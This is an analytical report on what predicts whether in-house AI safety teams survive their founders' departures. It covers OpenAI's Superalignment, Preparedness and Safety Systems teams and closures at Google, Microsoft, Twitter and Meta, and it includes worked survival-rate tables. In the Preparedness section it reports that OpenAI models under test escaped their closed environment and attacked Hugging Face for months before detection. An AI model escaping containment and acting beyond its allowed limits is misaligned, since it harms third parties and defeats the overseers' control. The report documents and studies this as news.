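# What predicts whether in-house AI safety teams survive their founding leaders

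## What are in-house AI safety teams, and what counts as surviving?

An in-house AI safety team is a named group inside an AI company whose main job is to study or reduce harm from the company's own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers of large AI models run such teams under names that include alignment, preparedness, safeguards, responsible AI and ethics. A team's founding leaders are the people who set it up and first led it. Several teams have closed around the time those people left. The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in 2023 to work on keeping very powerful future systems under control. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two co-leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, according to *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), an article on the technology news site TNW.

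To find out which in-house AI safety teams survive after their founding leaders leave, and why, we first need to define which teams count and what surviving means.

### What the teams do

Long-term alignment research is the work closest to academic science. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and these researchers study how to do that for systems more capable than today's. Some work on mechanistic interpretability, trying to identify which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Others look for ways to supervise models whose work people can no longer check unaided.

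Pre-release testing teams try to find out whether a new model could cause a catastrophe. At least 12 companies had published or announced policies for such testing by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most of these policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, and many of their measures are voluntary. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 followed the usual sequence, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies. OpenAI gathered internal and outside test results into a report on the model's capabilities. An internal advisory group concluded from it that one version, GPT-5-Thinking, had reached the company's "High" risk threshold, which obliges OpenAI to have safeguards in place before launch. The Preparedness team then compiled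 a second report on those safeguards, which outside testers had tried to break.

Product safety teams deal with systems that people already use. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center works on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and on classifiers (filters that catch harmful requests and answers).

Responsible AI or ethics teams test whether a system treats groups of people differently, help explain its outputs and document how colleagues built it. This work often began without a team. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Of these, 14 worked alone on their initiatives and 11 volunteered their time on top of their official jobs. In several cases the employer set up a full-time team only after volunteers had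 investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. Some of the interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020. The interviewers recruited by referral, so these proportions may not hold across the industry. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies for *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that dedicated posts have since become more common, but more than 120 of the studies describe companies that rank this work below the rest of AI development.

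### What a team needs from its company

A safety team depends on its company for staff, computing power, access to models and a say in releases. Deng and colleagues found repeated reports of severe understaffing in responsible AI. Companies assign engineers to model development first, and product groups set the deadlines for responsible AI checks.

Computing power (compute) is scarce because a chip running a safety experiment cannot at the same time train a stronger model or serve a paying customer. The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that gives 50 per cent of its compute to research on stronger models, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. These figures are assumptions, since no company publishes its real split in that form. In 2023, OpenAI launched its Superalignment team with a pledge of 20 per cent of the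 compute it had secured to date, over four years. Because the pledge covered a fixed stock of chips, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company acquired more.

Testers need access to the model itself early enough for their findings to matter. They often also need a "helpful-only" version, which its developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Two companies that answered the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) give such versions only to staff who apply with a research need, and only for a limited time.

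A say in releases is the hardest to get. Deng and colleagues review studies in which leaders push back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, and Rakova and colleagues recommend that companies create veto powers at several levels. How much each need matters probably depends on the kind of team. An alignment research group could do good work for years with no say in launches, but would have to stop within months without compute. Getting the model a few days late may hurt a pre-release testing team more than a smaller budget would.

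### Five fates

After a founding leader goes, a team can meet one of five fates.

- Persistence: the team keeps its people, its resources and its influence under a new head.
- Loss of resources: the team goes on with the same job but has fewer staff, less compute or later access to models.
- Ceremonial existence: the team keeps its name and public role and has little effect on what the company does.
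- Absorption: the team ends as a unit, but its work and some of its people move into another group.
- Dissolution: the team ends, and its members leave or scatter across the company.

The ceremonial team is an example of what organisation scholars call decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy or structure and its daily practice. Deng and colleagues write that early studies of responsible AI often noted such a gap between corporate AI principles and the daily work of technical staff.

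A team's name is a poor guide to whether the team has survived. Suppose an AI company has a twelve-person Biorisk Team that receives every new model six weeks before launch, and the company may not release the model until the team's head signs off. The founding head then resigns. In one scenario, the company appoints a successor and keeps the team's web page, but moves eight of the twelve members to product work, hands over new models two days before launch and treats the head's signature as advice. In another, the company abolishes the team and moves ten of its members into the group that trains the models, where they keep their tests, their six weeks with each model and their power to block a release. A researcher working from a list of team names would record a survivor in the first scenario and a closure in the second, even though only in the second can staff still stop a release over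 the risk of biological misuse.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both accounts appear in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and they agree that senior staff in other teams now own biological and cyber risk and report to the head of safety. That looks like absorption. The team's function may still have survived, because in early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the company's critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

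### What an outsider can see

Since names mislead, an outsider has to judge a team's condition from other signs. Six of them are at least partly public.

| Sign | What an outsider may see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | team names, now and then a rough number | transfers, unfilled posts, who does the work full time |
| Compute share | public pledges | the chips the team actually received |
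| Reporting line | announcements and leaked memos | whether the boss backs the team in a dispute |
| Publications | papers and their dates | work that managers shelved or cut short |
| Named head | titles, arrivals and departures | the head's budget and place in launch meetings |
| Power to delay a release | written policies, reports on released models | objections that leaders overruled |

Even the public half of the table has little data. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the name, mission and approximate technical headcount of each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave one, "10+", down from 20 to 30 in the institute's previous edition. The drop might reflect a cut or a change of definition, because the earlier figure covered three teams, including the one that does the last stages of model training, while the later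 figure covered only the Safety Center. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer. It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. A company that dislikes its grades from the institute may see little reason to reply.

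The answers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's answers listed Preparedness among its subteams and Johannes Heidecke as the leader of its safety systems work. The index came out in July 2026. Heidecke's departure became public that month, and OpenAI closed Preparedness at the end of it, according to the Financial Times. TNW wrote that the new reporting line, which puts the safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, became public through a staff memo reported by Wired.

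Publications are easier to count, but the count can rise even when a company dissolves a safety team. The Future of Life Institute tallies each company's research on extreme risks, and OpenAI's total rose from 2 items in 2023 to 12 in 2024, the year it dissolved its Superalignment team. Papers can appear long after the experiments, and other groups in the company publish too. The tally also leaves out most of what a responsible AI team would write, since it covers only work on large-scale misuse and misalignment.

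A safety team's compute is the sign of survival that outsiders would most like to see, but they are least likely to get it. Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and does not list safety separately. A separate entry for safety would not settle much because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to tell apart from research on stronger models, and honest safety work can advance a model's capabilities.

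### Counting closures

Even if an observer manages to classify every team, they can still count them incorrectly. Suppose ten teams are all founded on the same day and followed for four years.

| Team | Founder left | Team closed |
|---|---|---|
| A | end of year 1 | end of year 2 |
| B | end of year 1 | end of year 3 |
| C | end of year 2 | end of year 3 |
| D | end of year 2 | still open |
| E | end of year 3 | still open |
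| F | never left | end of year 2 |
| G, H, I, J | still in post | still open |

The hazard rate is the rate at which surviving teams close at a given time. Gan applies the same idea to AI catastrophe, using the probability per month that it happens if it has not happened yet. In the example, no team closes in year 1. Two of ten close in year 2, a hazard of 20 per cent, and two of the remaining eight close in year 3, a hazard of 25 per cent. The other six stay open through year 4. The teams were open for a total of 34 team-years (10 + 10 + 8 + 6) and four closed, or about 12 closures per 100 team-years. This rate depends on the definitions above, and it halves if B and C were absorptions and only dissolutions count.

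The six open teams are censored cases, meaning that they were still operating when observation ended, so we know only that their lifespans are at least four years. Leaving them out would make safety teams seem shorter-lived than they are. The four closed teams lasted two and a half years on average, but most of the ten teams had already lasted longer than that.

A second kind of censoring concerns founders. Teams G to J still have theirs, so nobody knows whether they would survive without them. An observer who collects news stories about departing leaders will miss these four, and also F, which closed while its founder was still in post. That leaves A to E, of which three closed, and the closure rate rises to 3 in 16 team-years, or about 19 per 100. A worse problem is that each of A to E had to be open when its founder left to be in the collection, so the collection shows no closures in its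 nine founder-led team-years. Comparing closure rates before and after a departure therefore requires all ten teams, which had one closure in 27 founder-led team-years, about 4 per cent a year, and three in the seven team-years after a departure, about 43 per cent. Counting G to J as teams that outlived their founders would be the opposite mistake, because their founders have not left.

One team's outcome can also change these numbers a lot. If C had stayed open through year 3, the 43 per cent would drop below 30, and the real record of AI safety teams is not much longer than this invented one.

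Leaders may also leave because their team is already failing, a problem that careful counting cannot remove. When Leike quit OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". As TNW reports it, he was complaining about conditions that came before his departure. Suppose the company in the example had taken away the compute of teams A, B and C some months before their founders resigned. The table would look the same, but the lost compute would have contributed more to the closures than the resignations did.

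## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams when their leaders left?

OpenAI has opened, merged and closed enough safety teams to allow comparisons within one company. When a team closes at one company and a similar team survives at another, the difference could come from the companies' owners, chief executives or finances. Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 after the board removed him, so all of its safety teams ultimately answered to him. The comparison is still loose because OpenAI grew very fast over these years, changed its legal structure in 2025 and spent much of 2026 preparing to list its shares, and many of the executives under Altman changed.

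### The staff who left to found Anthropic

Several of OpenAI's early safety staff left to found Anthropic, according to Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. They left around the turn of 2021. The best known were Dario Amodei, formerly vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, formerly vice-president of safety and policy. The founders came from several groups, so there is no single team whose closure can be dated.

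Safety work at OpenAI continued after those leaders left. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead alignment research. But unhappy staff could now move to Anthropic, a rival with its own safety research. Leike moved there in 2024, and John Schulman, who had taken over his work, followed a few months later.

A clearer case is the trust and safety division, which dealt with live products and whose head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December, OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to a report in The Information that Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) relays. The teams were Superalignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems, which would handle the safe release of models. The change was partly a reorganisation around existing teams, since OpenAI had announced Superalignment in July and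 Preparedness in October, but it still ended the division.

### Superalignment

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to reach its goal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Lawfare, a site for legal and security analysis, describes the promise more broadly as 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources, as many reports did. The pledge can be read in two ways. If it meant a fifth of that compute at all times, the team should have had it from the start. If it meant a total to use up by 2027, the team would have received only about a fifth of the total in the ten months it existed, even at a steady pace, and OpenAI could have provided most of it later without breaking the pledge.

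Fortune reported in May 2024 that the Superalignment team never received the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI has not published how much the team did receive. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had been "struggling for compute" in the preceding months, a complaint that does not depend on whether Fortune's report is correct.

The team had also lost several important members before its two leaders quit, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship*. Sutskever's position had weakened too. As a board member he had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and he lost his seat when Altman returned. Leike left a couple of days after Sutskever in May 2024. He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time".

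The team's troubles started well before its leaders left. Their resignations probably determined when OpenAI dissolved the team, since Lawfare notes that it did so almost at once, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. A better explanation is that OpenAI would not keep giving scarce chips to research that no current product needed. Lawfare argues more broadly that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, but that is hard to reconcile with the company's decision to keep Preparedness, which existed to measure that risk.

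OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the Superalignment team's members into its wider research, which would make this an absorption. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment research, then left for Anthropic that August. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people) had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo had left as a critic, and the count depends on whom he included. If he was even roughly right, dissolution describes Superalignment's end better, because many of the people OpenAI might have moved into other groups had left the company.

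### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on whether the company and the outside world were prepared for much more capable AI. The team ended when he resigned in October 2024. Part of its work passed to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

Brundage had run into difficulties over what he could publish. Fortune discusses his case alongside that of Helen Toner, a former board member whom Altman had criticised over a paper that implicitly faulted OpenAI. Brundage's team mainly produced advice and research papers, so limits on publishing were a loss of resources, much as a shortage of chips is for an alignment group, and this loss also came before the leader left.

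The team was easy to close because no model launch had to wait for its advice and, once its economic work had been reassigned, no group in the company obviously needed the rest. Its staff stayed on, at least at first, so absorption is the closest of the five fates, although only the economic work has a known new owner.

A month earlier, on 25 September 2024, Altman had announced another team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior researchers announced their departures the same day. OpenAI opened one safety team and closed another that autumn, so the total did not change.

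Accounts differ on what Mission Alignment was for. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news of its end. Ropek (2026), in TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's own description of the work as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". TNW calls the team the successor to Superalignment. If Platformer is right, the two teams had little in common beyond the word "alignment", and Mission Alignment hardly counts as a safety team, since promoting a mission differs from studying or reducing harm. Mission Alignment also had only seven people, according to Platformer, and no public pledge of compute, which is further evidence against calling it a successor.

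OpenAI closed the team after about 16 months. Platformer reported on 11 February 2026 that the company had done so "in recent weeks" and had moved all seven members to other teams. A spokesperson said they would do similar work there, according to Çıtak (2026) in the news site Dataconomy. Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist.

Mission Alignment closed before its founder left, the reverse of the usual order. Achiam announced his resignation in July 2026, after nine years at OpenAI and five months after the team closed. Matching each closed team with a leader who left within the same year would therefore wrongly count Mission Alignment as a team that ended when its founder quit.

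### Preparedness

OpenAI announced Preparedness, its pre-release testing team, in October 2023. Obsolete dates the team to that December, when the company published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy the team was to carry out. The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Preparedness team's first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024, with little public notice. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, began running the team day-to-day, according to Obsolete, which cites a report in The Information. Preparedness therefore survived its founding leader's departure within its first year, two months after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment.

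Candela stepped down in April 2025, and OpenAI spread the work across several teams. Decisions about risk went to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews test results before a release. Sandhini Agarwal had led the panel for two months by then, and a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". A former employee told Obsolete that staff could hardly tell what safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them, or who was working on them.

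A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI cut the time for safety testing from months to days. This was a serious loss for a team of testers, and it happened before the team changed leaders or at the same time. When Obsolete asked about the report, the spokesperson pointed to the second version of the Preparedness Framework.

By April 2025, the head of Preparedness had left, other teams were doing its work, and a panel was making its most important decisions, so an outsider could reasonably have recorded it as closed. In February 2026, however, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* still listed a head of preparedness among the company's staff.

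That month OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The break-in had gone on for months before anyone caught it, TNW reports. Outside experts immediately asked how OpenAI had applied its framework, which has two risk levels, High and Critical. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that if this incident did not reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require something more severe, such as a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Preparedness existed to make this judgment, and its head had been in the job for about five months.

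The Financial Times then reported that the team had closed at the end of July. The newspaper said OpenAI called the change part of streamlining before its share listing. TNW, working from that report, added that nobody seemed to have lost a job but that no single team now had the full picture. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had taken on a larger role in running the company, defended integrating safety and research more deeply, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

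On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team and said its risk leads report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget then corrected its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), writing that Scandinaro's exit as head was the only change. TNW added the denial to the top of its article, conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

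The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since they differ mainly over whether the specialists who now own the work still make up a team. OpenAI's statement identifies a common boss, whom the Financial Times account does not mention, but no new head of preparedness. The arrangement also resembles that of April 2025, when the work was spread out and the title later came back. If OpenAI appoints another head with their own staff, its denial that it disbanded the team will look right. If the post stays empty while Jain oversees the work along with the rest of safety, "absorbed" will describe what happened to Preparedness better than "disbanded" or "not disbanded".

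OpenAI's Preparedness team survived two changes of head, in 2024 and 2025, and at least its work continued after a third. The Preparedness Framework probably helped, because it required OpenAI to test its strongest models no matter who was in charge. The Superalignment team had no such requirement, only a research goal and a promise of computing power.

### Safety Systems

Safety Systems has had three heads and still exists. Lilian Weng led it until 2024, when she left to help found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, took over. In July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving too (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Wired). Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI before, became interim head. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson responding to the reports about Preparedness called her "our head of safety",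 without "interim".

In the July change, Mia Glaese, who already led alignment, also became vice-president over the safety teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in the memo to staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also said that safety staff would now be involved earlier in decisions about models and launches, while critics quoted by TNW expected them to lose leverage over releases.

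Responsibility for safety had already moved towards research that spring. IntelliGibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a blog post that relays a report in The Information, describes Altman handing responsibility for safety to Chen. The blog is a weak source, but its account fits what followed. Zeff also puts the reorganisation before Heidecke's resignation. Safety Systems therefore lost its separate reporting line to the top before its leader left, just as Superalignment lost compute before its leaders left.

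Safety Systems most likely kept going when other teams ended because its work was tied to product releases. OpenAI gave it the job of making model releases safe, and every large launch comes with a safety report. David Robinson, who led the writing of these reports, worked on 12 launches in three and a half years at the company, or about one every three and a half months, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If OpenAI had closed the group, it would have had to find other people to do this work before the next launch. Superalignment and AGI Readiness had no such deadline.

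Two other OpenAI units suggest that a tie to releases may protect safety work more than the unit that does it. OpenAI replaced its trust and safety unit even though it dealt with products people were already using. Preparedness tested models before launch, but whether it survived as a unit is disputed.

Safety Systems also had a successor from inside the company each time its leader left. Heidecke had been at OpenAI for about three years when he took over, and Jain had already led safety teams there. By contrast, OpenAI looked for a new head of trust and safety for months and gave up. Preparedness had no named head for most of a year, until OpenAI hired one from a competitor, who stayed about five months. OpenAI appointed no successor at AGI Readiness. Safety work might continue because product launches create demand for it, and having a successor ready might keep the unit together. This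 explanation fits OpenAI's history, but it comes from the same few cases, so it would have to be tested at other companies.

The timing of the departures also differed. Weng and Heidecke left about two years apart, and a functioning group remained each time. Superalignment lost both of its leaders in the same week, after it had already lost several members.

Other safety figures left the same summer as Heidecke. Agarwal, who was running the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). These exits do not by themselves show a quarrel about safety, because the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, also left within about a month of one another. One of Axios' sources described the wave as an overdue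 removal of weak leaders, though Simo left for health reasons. But Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were in a messy reorganisation when news of the escaped models came out.

Safety tests could still stop a release after these changes. In the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests, Constantin reported for TNW in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). Constantin does not say who made the decision, but a shelved launch is better evidence of influence than any team name, since a team with no real power could not have caused one.

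### The departures of autumn 2026

More people left that autumn. Months before the models escaped, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI's security was too weak, and executives told them that testing had to move fast to meet release dates, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, the Wall Street Journal reported. On 3 October Robinson explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without taking enough care, and that AI firms should learn from the layers of backup in nuclear power plants. He told Simon (2026), in the NPR interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*,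 that OpenAI's "culture is broken". The company replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. TechCrunch reported no link between his resignation and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

### The teams side by side

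Robinson also wrote that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. That is partly because the company kept doubling in size, so many employees were new. Still, an OpenAI team that lasts three years will probably lose its founding leader, whatever happens to safety work there. A departure alone is therefore a weak warning sign. The state of the team when the leader leaves and what the company does next are more informative.

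The dates for four of the teams are good enough to calculate a rough closure rate. Superalignment lasted 10 months, Mission Alignment 16, and Preparedness 33 up to its reported closure. Safety Systems had existed for at least 32 months when OpenAI confirmed Jain's role in August 2026. The total is 91 months, or about 7.6 team-years. If Preparedness survived, two teams closed, a rate of about 26 per 100 team-years. If it closed, as the Financial Times reported, three teams closed and the rate is about 40. The rate is a poor forecast because counting this one disputed team as closed raises it by half.

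The evidence on the order of events is somewhat firmer. For Superalignment, there is direct evidence that resources fell before the departures, because Leike described the shortage himself. The evidence for the other teams is thinner and concerns publishing limits, testing time or reporting lines rather than budgets. No public record shows any team's staff or compute in the months before and after a departure.

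| Team | Months alive | Leadership changes survived | Did resources fall before or after the leader left? | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety staff | unclear; leaders left around the turn of 2021 | not a single team | unknown | leaders founded Anthropic; alignment work continued under new staff |
| Trust and safety | start unclear; replaced by December 2023 | none; search for a successor failed | unknown | replaced by three teams |
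| Superalignment | 10 (July 2023 to May 2024) | none | before: compute and staff | dissolved |
| AGI Readiness | start unclear; ended October 2024 | none | before: limits on publishing; budget unknown | absorbed |
| Mission Alignment | 16 (September 2024 to early 2026) | none | unknown; team closed before its leader left OpenAI | absorbed |
| Preparedness | 33 (October 2023 to July 2026), or still open by OpenAI's account | two; the third is in dispute | before or around Candela's exit: testing time | disputed; probably absorbed |
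| Safety Systems | at least 32, still open | two | before Heidecke's exit: separate reporting line; budget unknown | persists, under a joint head of research and safety |

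## What happened at Google, Microsoft, Meta, Twitter and Anthropic?

OpenAI's history alone doesn't show whether what happened to its safety teams is typical or particular to one chief executive. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter had safety teams before OpenAI announced Superalignment, mostly to deal with bias and other harms from products already in use. Microsoft, Meta and Twitter each closed at least one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic still run research teams that work mainly on risks from more capable future systems, but most of those teams have not yet lost their leaders.

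### Google's Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI research team around 2017, and Timnit Gebru later joined her as co-lead. Fortune (2021) reported that in late 2020 Google executives demanded that Gebru retract a paper critical of the company's technology or remove its Google authors' names. She left in December 2020. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

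Two weeks later a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands for new policies and leadership. Mitchell stayed for about eleven weeks after Gebru's exit but was locked out of the company's network for the last five. When Google fired her on 19 February 2021, it said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data off its systems, according to a second report in Fortune (2021).

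Google had announced the day before that Marian Croak, a vice-president with patents in internet telephony, would lead a new centre for responsible AI inside Google Research. Ten teams, including Ethical AI, reported to her, and she reported to Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, according to the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ. The announcement did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, the technology site VentureBeat noted, and it did not address the team's call for steps to rebuild trust.

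Croak said in May 2021 that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding, but she gave no timetable or budget. A year later, some former team members told Tech Brew (2022) that they had seen little progress on either promise. They may not have known about hiring after they left, but Google had given no figures to check their account against. Even a total of 200 would not have shown how the original group had fared, because it was only part of the department being counted.

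The Ethical AI team therefore survived the departure of both founding leaders, at least on the organisation chart. What happened to it after 2022 is unclear. Dean, who headed its reporting line in 2021, left Google in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

### Microsoft's closed team and its surviving office

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets AI rules and principles for the whole company, but closed its Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply them. The team worked inside the AI organisation and, among other things, designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how a product could hurt people. The fullest account of the closure is Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on a recording of an internal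 meeting.

The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president who announced the change, told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He said the team was "evolving", not going away, and that more of its work would pass to product groups. On 6 March 2023 he called the remaining staff to a video meeting and told them Microsoft was eliminating the team.

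Microsoft was then cutting 10,000 jobs, about 5 per cent of its workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. The team's seven members made up 0.07 per cent of those cuts, so the savings can hardly have mattered. The layoffs probably explain why the team was dissolved in March, but it had already lost most of its resources in October, when it was reduced to seven people, and Montgomery gave speed as the reason for that reduction.

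The team's work could also be inconvenient for Microsoft. In 2022 the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from text, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly and so threaten their income. It proposed blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. A lawyer could later use a memo like this against the company, a risk Platformer raises about such teams generally.

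Several things could explain why the Office survived. It writes general rules, so it rarely has to tell one product group to wait. It also served the whole company, while Ethics and Society sat under an executive whose bosses wanted faster launches. And Microsoft could close Ethics and Society and still point to other teams, since Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risk afterwards. Microsoft made this defence, saying it had added people in product teams and in the Office over six years.

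The comparison is useful because both units had the same chief executive, public principles and round of layoffs, but it is little evidence about the effect of losing a founder. Natasha Crampton, who had led the Office since its early days, still ran it in 2023, so it had not yet had to survive her departure. Platformer does not connect the closure of Ethics and Society with any leader's exit. A former employee said that colleagues had not known how to apply the Office's principles until Ethics and Society showed them, so the Office's survival does not mean that this work survived. It is unclear whether the Office has kept its staff and influence since 2023.

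### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team was known as META (unrelated to Facebook's parent company). Rumman Chowdhury, who joined Twitter in 2021, led the team but was probably not its first leader. Under her, it ran a competition that paid outsiders to find bias in Twitter's algorithms. According to TechPoint, an Indiana technology group, the team moved out of the research division about two years before it ended, to work alongside product teams as a company priority.

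Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and dismissed almost half its staff, about 3,700 people, within about a week. According to the Indian news site The Quint, he said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Gizmodo reported that Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show she had lost access to her work email, and that around half a dozen members of her team wrote that they had lost their jobs. The Quint reported that the whole team was cut, but according to a personal blog post, *Getting laid off* (2022), one person was kept.

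Losses on that scale explain why a new owner would cut jobs, but not why nearly all of this team went when about half the company stayed. If Musk had picked people by tossing a coin, a team of ten would have had about a 1% chance of losing nine or more members. Managers often cut whole functions at once, and Twitter's human rights team went the same week. But cutting a whole function means somebody judged that the company could do without ethics work. Chowdhury thought ideology played a part. In an interview quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), she said that people misread ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when the work is scientific.

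Chowdhury and her team lost their jobs together, so her departure cannot have caused the closure. The change of owner led to both. As with Mission Alignment at OpenAI, matching closed teams with departed leaders would wrongly suggest that the leader's departure caused the closure.

### Meta's three teams

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, dissolved its civic integrity team in December 2020, a few weeks after the US presidential election. Samidh Chakrabarti led the team, which worked on election interference and misinformation. It counts as an AI safety team only to the extent that Facebook's ranking algorithms spread these harms. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former member who gave internal documents to the press and regulators, described the closure as a betrayal. Facebook replied that it had not disbanded the work and had moved the staff into a larger central integrity group. OpenAI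 and the Financial Times disagreed similarly over Preparedness in 2026. Chakrabarti left Facebook in 2021, so here too the team closed before its leader left.

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team's job was to consider the possible downsides of the company's own products, and a Meta vice-president had publicly praised it a year earlier (Taylor 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). It is unclear who first led the team and whether that person had left before it closed.

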